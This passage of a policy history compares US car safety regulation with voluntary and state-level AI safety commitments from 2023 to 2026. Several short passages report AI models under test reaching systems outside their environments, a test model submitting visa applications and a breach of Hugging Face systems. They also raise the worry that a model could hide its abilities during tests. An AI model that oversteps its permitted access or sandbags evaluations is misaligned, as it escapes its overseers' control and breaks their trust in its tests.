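Windshields are an even better example of voluntary improvement. Every American car from the 1966 model year had a new type of windshield, and those cars went on sale a year before Congress passed the Act. The plastic layer was twice as thick and more loosely bonded to the glass, so it bulged instead of tearing when a head hit it. Kahane compared cars from the five model years on either side of the change. Among front-seat occupants in frontal crashes serious enough that a car had to be towed, the rate of serious cuts from the windshield was 74 percent lower in the newer cars.

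The energy-absorbing steering column came later, when carmakers already expected a federal rule. All 1967 cars that GM, Chrysler and American Motors built in North America had one. So did every 1968 car, including those built before the standard took effect.

Kahane estimated the column's effect by comparing deaths in 1966 and 1968 cars, using national records for 1975 to 1979. In frontal crashes, 2,119 drivers and 1,048 passengers died in the 1966 cars, or 2.02 drivers per passenger. In the 1968 cars, 2,573 drivers and 1,463 passengers died, or 1.76 drivers per passenger. Since only drivers sit behind the column, the lower ratio suggests that the column cut their deaths in these crashes by 13 percent. A second comparison, with drivers who died in side and rear impacts, gave 11.1 percent, and Kahane averaged the two to get 12.1 percent. The 13 percent estimate may be slightly low, because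 instrument panels were becoming safer for passengers in the same years.

Without a rule, the same companies adopted energy-absorbing steering columns in light trucks at different times. The steering column standards did not cover light trucks until September 1981. GM fitted the columns to all of its light trucks by 1973, but some other manufacturers waited until the 1981 deadline, thirteen years after every new car had one. The delay was partly technical, because some full-sized vans had nearly vertical columns that could not easily pass the test, but this would not explain the delay for ordinary pickups.

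Head restraints, which stop the head from snapping back when another car hits from behind, spread most abruptly. GSA required them in government cars built from October 1967, yet only 12 percent of all 1968 models had them. Government purchasing was unlikely to spread them because a factory can easily leave them off some cars. A federal rule for all cars took effect on 1 January 1969, midway through the model year, and 88 percent of 1969 models had them. The rule did not cover light trucks until September 1991, and most American pickups first got head restraints between 1989 and 1992. Most vans and sport utility vehicles already had them by 1983, before any rule required it.

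Adjustable head restraints reduced injuries to drivers in rear impacts by about 10 percent, and restraints built into the seat reduced them by about 17 percent. Kahane found no measurable effect on deaths.

Carmakers also improved the middle and lower parts of the instrument panel, which no standard covered. In 1966 and 1970, federal officials proposed limits on how hard these parts could be, but they never adopted them. Manufacturers softened and reshaped the panels anyway, mostly in the late 1960s, and Kahane estimates that this saved 400 to 700 front-seat passengers a year. Their own researchers had worked out how a panel should slow an unbelted passenger, and cheaper plastics made the change easier. The repeated proposals may also have encouraged manufacturers to make it.

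So carmakers could make large improvements without a legal requirement, especially when they expected one. The mandate mattered most for the features and vehicles that companies would otherwise have left until last.

### Counting the lives saved

NHTSA's estimates of lives saved start from the people who died in crashes, because nobody can identify the people who would have died without a better steering column. Those survivors appear in the records as injured or not at all.

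Suppose a feature cuts the risk of death by a share e, and F people died in cars that had it. If N people would have died without the feature, then F = N × (1−e), so N = F/(1−e). The feature therefore prevented N − F = F × e/(1−e) deaths. With 10,000 deaths and e = 0.2, N is 12,500 and the feature prevented 2,500 deaths. Taking 20 percent of the 10,000 would give 2,000, which is too low because the 10,000 excludes the people the feature saved.

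Most cars have several safety features, so Kahane removes them one at a time, starting with the newest. In his example, 381 belted drivers die in frontal crashes with other vehicles, in cars with air bags and energy-absorbing columns. Air bags cut the risk by 25.3 percent, so without them 510 would have died. Without belts, which cut the remaining risk by 42 percent, the number rises to 879, and without the columns also, it rises to 1,000. Removing the features in a different order would change the number of lives credited to each, but not the total of 619 saved.

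In *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, Kahane applied this method to every year from 1960 to 2012 and estimated that 613,501 lives were saved in total. The table gives his estimates for occupants of cars and light trucks, who account for nearly all of the lives saved.

| Year | Occupants who died | Occupants saved | Share of potential deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 28,183 | 115 | 0.4 percent |
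| 1966 | 39,130 | 334 | 0.9 percent |
| 1972 | 40,103 | 2,178 | 5.2 percent |
| 1978 | 34,988 | 3,964 | 10.2 percent |
| 1984 | 30,177 | 4,758 | 13.6 percent |
| 1988 | 34,245 | 11,216 | 24.7 percent |
| 2000 | 32,241 | 22,225 | 40.8 percent |
| 2012 | 21,696 | 27,518 | 55.9 percent |

The early gains were slow because old cars stayed on the road for years after the standards took effect. The fastest increase came between 1984 and 1988, when states began making people wear the seat belts that federal law already required in their cars. Seat belts account for 329,715 of the lives saved, more than half the total. Energy-absorbing steering columns account for about 80,000 and better door locks for about 42,000.

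The Congressional Research Service's 2017 briefing, *Issues with Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards*, credits the federal standards with saving more than 600,000 lives. Kahane does not credit the standards with his whole total, which includes lives saved by features that carmakers installed before any rule, by improvements that no rule required, and by state belt laws. Many of the 42,000 people saved by door locks would have lived without the 1966 Act.

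NHTSA had earlier claimed too much credit for the fall in the death rate. In Gregory (1976), the agency's head told a House subcommittee that about 75,000 people would have died in 1973 at the 1966 death rate, instead of 55,000, and that vehicle safety programmes deserved credit for most of the improvement. Kahane later estimated that all vehicle safety technology saved 2,576 lives in 1973, about an eighth of that 20,000 difference. Other influences had a larger effect in those years, including new interstate highways and baby boomers ageing out of their most dangerous driving years.

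### Peltzman's challenge

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman published *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*, which argued that the standards had not reduced road deaths. Engineering studies had implied that deaths would be 20 percent higher without the required safety devices. Peltzman thought these studies did not account for the possibility that the death rate would have kept falling without regulation, or that drivers would take more risks in safer cars.

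To test this, he used data from 1947 to 1965 to estimate how the death rate depended on income, the cost of accidents, drinking, speed, the share of young drivers and a general trend. He then projected the rate for the years after 1965 and found that the actual rate was about as high. His national figures suggested that the standards had saved some occupants, but that more pedestrians had died and more non-fatal accidents had occurred. One would expect this if people drove less carefully in safer cars.

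The behavioural argument, that drivers who feel safer will crash more often, is reasonable in principle. If a device cuts the risk of dying in a crash by 20 percent, a 25 percent increase in crashes would cancel the benefit. Drivers could respond this way without thinking about their steering columns, as long as they felt safer. But they can only adjust to protection they notice, and few people know how far their steering column will collapse.

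Leon Robertson, an injury prevention researcher, replied in 1977 that Peltzman's data contained errors and that his model failed to predict death rates even before regulation. In 1981 Robertson published a comparison of death rates per mile in cars of different model years. He estimated that the federal standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths from 1975 to 1978, and found no sign that cars meeting the standards killed more pedestrians.

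Robertson's comparison included any extra crashes that overconfident drivers caused, so it addressed Peltzman's argument directly. But his estimate is probably too high, at more than two and a half times Kahane's total of about 14,000 for the same four years. By the late 1970s, cars that predated the standards were around ten years old, and their drivers may have differed from those of newer cars. Worn brakes and tyres could also have made the older cars more dangerous.

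John Graham, a policy analyst, and Steven Garber reworked Peltzman's statistics in 1984. They found that his result depended heavily on the mathematical form of his model, and that other plausible forms implied that regulation had saved many lives. The same year, Graham and the economist Robert Crandall found some evidence that drivers offset the benefits of safer cars, but only in part. A 2003 study of state seat belt laws by Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that greater belt use reduced deaths among occupants and did not significantly increase deaths among other people.

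Kahane's figures alone cannot settle the dispute. His method compares people in similar crashes, so it would miss an increase in the number of crashes, and he says his total assumes people would have driven the same way without the technology. But his figures help explain Peltzman's result. According to Kahane, vehicle technology was preventing only about 5 percent of occupants' deaths by 1972. A projection based on nineteen years of data could easily miss an effect that small, whether or not drivers were taking more risks.

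Peltzman was therefore probably right that early claims for the standards were exaggerated and that many deaths would have been avoided anyway. The evidence is much weaker for his stronger conclusion that drivers cancelled out the benefits.

### From standards to recalls

The first standards caused little conflict because, as Gregory put it, "adoption of standard practice was palatable to the regulated industry". NHTSA met more resistance when it asked carmakers for things they were not already doing.

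The Bureau also had little capacity to check whether manufacturers obeyed. Manufacturers certify their own cars, and the agency tests a sample after the cars go on sale. In 1969 Brenner called this enforcement "little more than a token effort". The Bureau had no laboratory of its own. Its contractors ran 414 full tests on new tyres, and 38 tyres, about one in eleven, failed at least one requirement.

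In *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), law professor Jerry Mashaw and lawyer David Harfst found that NHTSA began by trying to force carmakers to develop better technology, but from the mid-1970s increasingly retreated to recalling cars with defects. The new standards it did issue mostly required equipment already in use.

Mashaw and Harfst put much of the blame on the courts. To defend a standard, the agency had to show that it was practicable, its tests were objective and the evidence supported it, often before anyone had built the equipment in large numbers. In 1972 a federal appeals court sent back a rule on automatic restraints because the agency had not specified the test dummy precisely enough. Another court overturned important parts of the truck brake standard in 1978. Recalls were much easier to defend because the agency only had to show that a part was failing in a significant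 number of vehicles and that the failure was dangerous.

Cars from the 1974 model year had an interlock that prevented the engine from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts. According to Gregory, lap belt use in these cars was more than twice the average, and shoulder belt use was more than eight times the normal level. But drivers hated the device, and in October 1974 Congress banned NHTSA from requiring it. The same law required manufacturers to repair safety defects for free.

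The agency also depended on carmakers for information. Gregory said the industry was the main source of cost estimates and tended to overstate them by pricing early, added-on equipment instead of later versions built into the car. Congress refused him money for crash recorders, which would have filled some of the old gaps in the data.

Air bags show how long a contested standard could take. NHTSA first issued a rule for automatic restraints in 1970, then revised and delayed it several times. The Reagan administration withdrew the rule in 1981, the Supreme Court found in 1983 that the administration had not given adequate reasons, and a new version followed in 1984. Carmakers could comply by installing self-fastening belts, but Albaum recounts that customers preferred air bags because they thought them safer. By the early 1990s air bags were helping to sell cars, and companies that had fought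 the rule were advertising them. Market demand spread the technology only after regulation had put enough air bags on the road for people to learn that they worked.

Less prominent standards also stalled. In 1974 NHTSA proposed requiring taller head restraints that drivers could not leave in the wrong position. At the time, people left three-quarters of adjustable restraints down. Kahane estimated that fixed or built-in restraints in every car would prevent 85,000 injuries a year, compared with 52,000 for adjustable ones. The agency did not adopt the proposal and did not issue a stricter height requirement until 2004.

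Recalls were numerous from the start. By March 1969 manufacturers had announced 360 campaigns covering 11.2 million vehicles, and about 23 percent of those vehicles were in campaigns that the Bureau had prompted. The Congressional Research Service counts 1,039 recalls in 2016, of which NHTSA influenced 92. Recalls protect people from parts that do not work as their makers intended, but not from a weak roof on a car that works as intended. Many owners also never bring their cars in. Between 2013 and 2015, owners completed only 49 percent of the repairs in recalls of more than a million vehicles.

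NHTSA therefore needed staff, data and political support as well as legal power. According to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026), Congress ordered the agency to issue 22 rules between 2012 and 2015. By 2022 it had finished six, all of them late. Its staff then fell from a peak of 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026.

Carmakers still faced the old complaint in June 2025, when Representative Frank Pallone said at a hearing that they had not widely adopted proven ways of reducing the death toll, then almost 40,000 a year (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Looking Under the Hood*, 2025).

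### The automatic braking pledge

NHTSA's slow rulemaking was one reason it tried a voluntary agreement again. In March 2016 the agency and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) announced that twenty carmakers, with more than 99 percent of the American market, would make automatic emergency braking standard. These systems use cameras or radar to detect an imminent collision and apply the brakes if the driver does not. They prevent crashes or reduce the speed of impact, so the pledge is a test of voluntary action more than of crashworthiness.

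The companies promised to fit the brakes to nearly all cars and lighter trucks by September 2022, and to heavier pickups and vans by September 2025. NHTSA expected this to happen three years sooner than it would under a rule. IIHS estimated that getting the brakes three years sooner would prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries.

The carmakers kept the main promise. IIHS reported that all twenty had fitted automatic braking to at least 95 percent of their lighter vehicles in the production year ending in August 2023. It had also found that the system roughly halved rear-end crashes.

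The pledge had several advantages over SAE's standards of the 1950s and 1960s. Nearly every competitor joined, so no company had to worry that its rivals would sell cheaper cars without the equipment. The pledge set a deadline and a numerical target that anyone could check, and NHTSA and IIHS published each company's progress every year. IIHS had also been testing the systems since 2013 and counted the results towards its safety awards, which carmakers use in advertising, so buyers could compare models, which they could not do in Cornell's day. The companies also knew that NHTSA could write a rule if they failed.

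But the pledge's requirements, like those of SAE's first belt standard, were low enough for every company to accept. A car could qualify if it slowed by 10 mph in a test at 25 mph, so it could still hit the car in front at 15 mph. The pledge did not require cars to brake for pedestrians. IIHS found that systems that did so reduced pedestrian crashes by 27 percent overall but made no difference on unlit roads at night.

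In 2021 Congress ordered NHTSA to write a mandatory standard, and the agency issued it in May 2024. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) requires forward collision warnings and automatic braking for both vehicles and pedestrians on all new light vehicles. Cars must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians in the dark. A car at 62 mph has about six times as much kinetic energy as one at 25 mph, so the rule is much harder to meet than the pledge. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent 24,000 injuries a year.

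Carmakers had until September 2029 to comply. Some asked the agency to reconsider, and in November 2024 it clarified a few details but refused their other requests. Their trade association sued in January 2025. On 24 November 2026 the agency proposed moving the deadline to September 2031 for major carmakers and September 2032 for small manufacturers. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announced the change. Despite that title, the extension is still a proposal, and the public has 60 days from its publication in the Federal Register to comment.

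NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said automatic braking was already standard on almost all light vehicles but the technology had "not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding collisions at high speed and in low light. The agency is also asking for evidence on how often the systems brake for no reason, which could itself cause crashes. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which called the change "an unnecessary delay". The group found the delay especially odd because the government was speeding up approval of driverless cars, which also rely on automatic braking.

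If NHTSA's estimate is right for each year's new cars over their lifetimes, a two-year delay could lead to about 700 more deaths. The true number would be lower if many cars met the standard early, or if carmakers could not have met the 2029 deadline safely.

The pledge put basic automatic braking into nearly every new car at least six years before a rule could have. But it gave companies no reason to go beyond its modest test, which did not cover high speeds or darkness, and their cars still perform poorly in those conditions.

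## 2023 to 2026: Voluntary AI safety commitments

Unlike the automatic braking pledge, AI companies' first major safety promises to the US government had no deadline, performance test or public progress reports. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

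According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect unreleased models from theft and reward outsiders who found flaws. They also promised to develop ways to label AI-generated sound and images, publish their models' abilities and limits, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change. The July version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market.

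At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies went further. Each promised to set limits on the risk it would accept and to publish a safety framework, a policy explaining how it would test its models and what it would do if one proved dangerous. They also agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those limits (quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025). Twenty companies signed, but eight of them had not published a framework by late 2025.

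The White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI) followed on 29 September 2026. The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX's xAI signed it. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of protection: internal controls on each model, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee everything.

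The accord had no deadlines at first. In December the companies agreed to form their teams, hire their auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by that date.

### Which promises companies kept

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. They looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024 that each of the 16 companies had done what it promised. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole group settled the rest.

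The average company satisfied 53 percent of the questions. OpenAI did best, with 83 percent, and Apple did worst, with 13 percent, although Apple had signed only five months before the evidence closed. The results varied even more from one promise to another:

| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Report uses for which the model is unsuitable | 15 |
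| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Test for all the risks the commitment names | 2 |
| Share information with the government | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Every company reported what its model could do, which is also how companies advertise. They did much worse at protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. Eleven companies showed no evidence of doing any of the three things they had promised on this, and the average score was 17 percent. (The paper also gives 22.9 percent, but that cannot be right. None of the other five companies satisfied more than two of the three questions, so the average could not exceed 10 out of 48, or 21 percent.)

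A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company might have good reasons for keeping its security arrangements private. The promise to protect model weights also made little sense for several signatories, which mostly did not develop models and so had few weights to protect. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but some did so only because they made no models that produced either.

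The researchers were also generous where the wording was vague. They gave Meta credit for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms makes some abuse impossible to detect.

These results partly support the lack-of-enforcement explanation. Companies faced no penalty for breaking any of the promises, and they most often kept the ones that helped them sell their products. But OpenAI scored six times as high as Apple even though neither faced penalties, so the lack of penalties cannot explain the difference between them. Similarly, Ford and GM made different decisions about seat belts in 1955, when no rules applied to either company.

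The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, averaged 74 percent, against 41 percent for the other ten companies. The Forum has published guidance on carrying out voluntary commitments, which may have helped. The commitments also fitted its members' businesses best. Wang and colleagues could not tell how much the promises had changed what any company did, and some of the high scorers were probably already doing much of this work. The same problem arises with the door locks of the early 1960s.

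### What the companies' own frameworks promise

A company can easily keep a promise that requires very little of it, so *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined the promises themselves. Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI companies' risk management, scored twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance.

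Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 percent, and the Canadian company Cohere's scored lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. GSA's 1965 draft requirement for padding had the same weakness.

The criteria are demanding and come from an earlier proposal led by one of the same researchers. The researchers assessed only what companies had written down, so a low score does not prove that a company behaves badly. But the frameworks are supposed to let outsiders judge a company's decisions in advance, and vague wording defeats that purpose. Many companies said they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, without making clear who would decide.

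Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54 percent, three times the median, if it adopted the best practice from the twelve frameworks on every criterion. A law that started from existing practice, as the first federal car standards did, could therefore raise most companies' commitments a long way while requiring only what at least one company had already promised.

The gap was widest for governance, meaning who makes safety decisions and who checks them. The best practices would score 75 percent, compared with a median of 20 percent. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The 2026 accord addresses this weakness with internal teams, outside auditors and board committees.

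### Changed promises and a restricted model

Some companies have weakened their frameworks without clearly explaining why, according to Stelling and colleagues. Several also measure a model's risk against what competitors have already released. If every company does this, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them, although withholding a model may do little good when people can get the same dangerous ability elsewhere.

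OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that commitment with a more conditional one, arguing that pausing alone could leave less careful developers in the lead.

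Representative Bennett described the same competitive problem among carmakers in 1959. The AI companies' argument is stronger in one respect, because they can argue that a rival's progress endangers the public as well as their own sales. Both arguments support a rule that covers every company more than they support separate promises.

Companies have sometimes restricted access to their models anyway. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had limited its model Mythos to a small group of trusted partners, such as large technology companies and banks, and was adding another 150 organisations. No law required this. The restriction is evidence against the strongest form of the lack-of-enforcement explanation, that companies never give up sales for safety unless somebody forces them to. But selling to large companies first may have reduced the revenue Anthropic lost, and it could widen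 access whenever it chose.

### Who writes the standards

Companies have written most of the rules they promise to follow. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, the Seoul commitments drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said the companies' leaders had drafted the principles behind the 2026 accord (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026).

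The companies will apparently write the accord's minimum standards too. According to a White House statement that Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the signatories committed to having "minimum internal standards for internal controls" in place by 31 January. The word "internal" suggests that each company will set its own. The six also agreed to meet regularly to establish common standards and best practices. Two senior officials run a government working group on the accord, so the administration may influence the standards, but it has not said that it will approve or reject them.

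The carmakers never had this much control over the seat belt standard. They held only half the seats on SAE's belt committee, and even the board the industry proposed in 1966 would have had an outside chairman.

Letting companies go first had some justification, because in 2023 they knew more about testing advanced models than most officials did, and nobody had a finished standard for them to adopt. Separate frameworks also avoid the worst feature of SAE's voting rules, which let a few members block a stricter standard. Cohere could not stop Anthropic from writing a more detailed framework, though it did not have to follow Anthropic's. If the six signatories now write common standards and all of them have to agree, they could end up with the "lowest common denominator" that Henry Wakeland warned about at SAE.

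The clearest evidence of industry influence comes from an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It set up a voluntary process for developers to give the government early access to their most advanced models. A May draft had allowed the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer released it to other trusted partners. According to a consultant cited by PPC Land, Trump was due to sign that version but delayed after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and his former AI adviser.

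The signed version cut the period from 90 days to 30, which was most of the reduction some industry officials had sought. They had wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Defense One accurately headlined its report *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

A month may still be long enough to find serious problems, and the shorter period may have persuaded more companies to take part. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order. But the change resembles the one to GSA's steering column test, which apparently also became easier between draft and publication.

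### What happens if a company breaks its word

The June order gives the government no authority to approve or block a model's release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). A participating company can release its model even after receiving a warning about it.

The accord has no announced penalties either. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other" because they would be at risk if something went wrong. Competitors have a reason to watch one another, since an accident at one company could bring regulation for all. But the threat of regulation also gives them a reason to keep problems quiet, and they cannot easily inspect each other's unreleased models.

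The administration has used stronger language since then. In October its AI task force told companies that late reporting, inadequate corrections and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported that this first action was prompted by an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. But *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting that week. The task force began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. That period will end in mid-February 2027, about two weeks after the companies' standards are due.

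The outside auditors are the accord's best substitute for enforcement. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, pointed out that the companies have a date for hiring auditors but no deadline for finishing the audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, added that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or ask an auditor to examine only the controls it expects to pass.

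Desai's objection is sound, although she runs a company that sells AI audits and could gain business from stricter rules for auditors. The American Seat Belt Council at least had one laboratory test all its members' belts against one standard. Under the accord, the auditors report to a committee of the audited company's board. Unless that company publishes their findings, customers and officials may never learn that it failed an audit.

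Lawsuits can impose costs that the accord does not. OpenAI faces a class action over its models' breach of systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* also notes that Anthropic's prospectus for selling shares to the public warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A large enough award would cost a company more than the capped fines in the 1966 Act. But courts usually act after the harm has occurred, and it is often unclear which law applies.

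There is a reasonable case for starting with voluntary commitments. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies can use them to try different methods and to follow one approach across countries with different laws. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation. Speed is another advantage, since the accord's standards are due four months after the signing, whereas GSA's changes took more than a year to apply.

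House Speaker Mike Johnson argued that new technology had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier congressional report on AI. SAE had made a similar argument against writing its belt standard into law. New technology can make standards obsolete, but Congress dealt with this problem for cars by letting an agency update the standards while still requiring companies to comply.

Voluntary commitments also work better when companies expect a law if they fail, as carmakers did with the 1967 steering columns and the braking pledge. The accord says that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense. But Trump opposes federal AI legislation, and Congress could not agree on any when he signed the accord, so the companies had less reason to expect a federal law than carmakers had in 1966.

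### The government as a customer

The federal government could also set safety conditions for the AI it buys, as GSA eventually did for cars. A July 2025 executive order requires agencies to buy only language models that prioritise accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. Accuracy has some bearing on safety, since a wrong answer about a medicine could hurt someone. But these conditions concern the content of a model's answers and do not require its developer to show that it resists misuse, stays within its permitted systems or has passed an outside audit. The order's purpose is plain from its title on the White House website, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". GSA's 1965 standards for cars, by contrast, were almost entirely about safety.

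### Blaming the user

Americans used to joke that the most dangerous part of a car was "the nut behind the wheel", meaning the driver. AI companies can similarly blame harm on people who break their terms of use.

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They alleged that its chatbot, ChatGPT, had encouraged him and discussed methods with him. In its court filing that November, OpenAI attributed his death at least partly to his "misuse" of the product. The company said its terms barred people under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred anyone from using it for self-harm. It said ChatGPT had told him more than 100 times to seek help.

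The warnings are relevant to what OpenAI did to prevent his death. The terms of use are a weaker defence, because a company with so many users can predict that some will be teenagers in distress. William Haddon's argument about drivers' mistakes applies here too, since a rule against self-harm does little to protect a teenager who is already suicidal, just as a speed limit does little to protect a passenger once the car is crashing.

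However, a legal defence doesn't fully show how a company thinks about safety. OpenAI had introduced parental controls for ChatGPT two months before it filed this reply. GM was similarly inconsistent when it made the roadsides at its proving ground safer for cars that ran off the road, but it mostly wanted other people to change the roads, whereas OpenAI was changing its own product.

Trump also spoke mainly about users after he signed the accord. He expected people to use advanced models for good, and said that when they did not, "we are going to nab them". Duball noted that Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to do this but left out the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers from companies. This focus on users resembles the traffic policy of the 1950s, when enforcement meant policing drivers.

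Yet the accord he had just signed is largely about the product. Its first layer requires companies to monitor their models' abilities and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend) and to ensure that models do not hack into systems. The 2023 commitments also began with testing the model. The Action Program of 1946, by contrast, included no request for design changes to new cars.

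Developers would find it hard to blame users for some recent failures. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed that models under test reached systems outside their test environments. In these cases the company was in effect both manufacturer and driver. A company might instead blame the model for acting on its own, but the lawyers suing OpenAI over Hugging Face argue that this is no defence.

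The companies' frameworks are less balanced than the accord. They concentrate on dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, which often involve a malicious person. Stelling and colleagues found much less about how companies would prevent a loss of control over the model itself, and most companies described open research on this problem rather than actual safeguards. But even the measures against malicious users, such as filters that block dangerous answers, are changes to the product. Blaming the user may help a company in court, but it has not kept AI developers from working on their models, whereas the focus on drivers kept officials from considering the car.

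### How far the comparison with cars goes

Having few companies in an industry makes an agreement easier to reach, but not stricter. The leaders of six AI developers could sign the accord on one afternoon. The American car industry of 1961 was just as concentrated, with five major manufacturers, so the small number of AI developers is not a reason to think AI is easier to govern than cars were.

A bigger difference between the carmakers and the AI developers is what their leaders say. In 1959 the AMA opposed every safety bill before Roberts's subcommittee, and in 1961 GM's president mocked people who wanted to make crashes less harmful. After signing the accord, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI had "very real risks" and that ways of dealing with them were "still under discussion". Several developers had called for slower development of the most advanced models. OpenAI's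 head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said in June that democratic institutions should develop safety frameworks.

These statements make it harder for the companies to claim later that nobody knew of the dangers, but they do not show that the companies will accept a particular rule. The carmakers also supported safety in general terms. Some AI industry officials fought for a shorter government review in the same weeks that others welcomed the idea of a review.

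AI models also change much faster than cars. Wang and colleagues scored each company on the main model it had at the end of 2024, and companies have released many newer ones since. A test that is difficult today may soon be too easy, so a fixed standard could become outdated faster than SAE's first belt standard did. But a developer that runs a model on its own computers can correct a fault for all its users at once, while carmakers have to wait for owners to replace their cars or bring them in for repair. Developers lose this advantage when they let people download a model's weights, because they cannot recall the copies.

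Stelling and colleagues borrow their criteria from older industries but doubt that AI companies can learn about safety in the same way. Those industries improved gradually by studying accidents, as Cornell's researchers did. Stelling and colleagues argue that some AI accidents could be too large or too permanent to learn from, and that new abilities may appear before anyone has prepared safeguards. They also argue that a model might hide what it can do during a test, which a door latch could not do.

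## 2025 and 2026: State AI laws and incident records

Three states have turned some of the companies' promises into legal duties for developers of frontier AI: California in September 2025, New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. As of early December 2026, only California's law is in force, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have made developers test their models and build in a way to shut them down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended an approach of "trust but verify", and Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed that advice. Newsom signed SB 53, which Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* described as less strict than SB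 1047 and focused on reporting.

### What the three laws require

The laws share most of their definitions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations (single calculations). Most duties fall on "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. Such an incident could happen, for example, if a model helped someone make a biological weapon or escaped its developer's control.

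SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, review it every year and publish any changes within 30 days. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model. Every three months they must send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* also lists a duty not to lie about these risks or about following the framework.

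The laws differ mainly in their deadlines, fines and audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) is the source for the California fine, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* is the source for the New York fines.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
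|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
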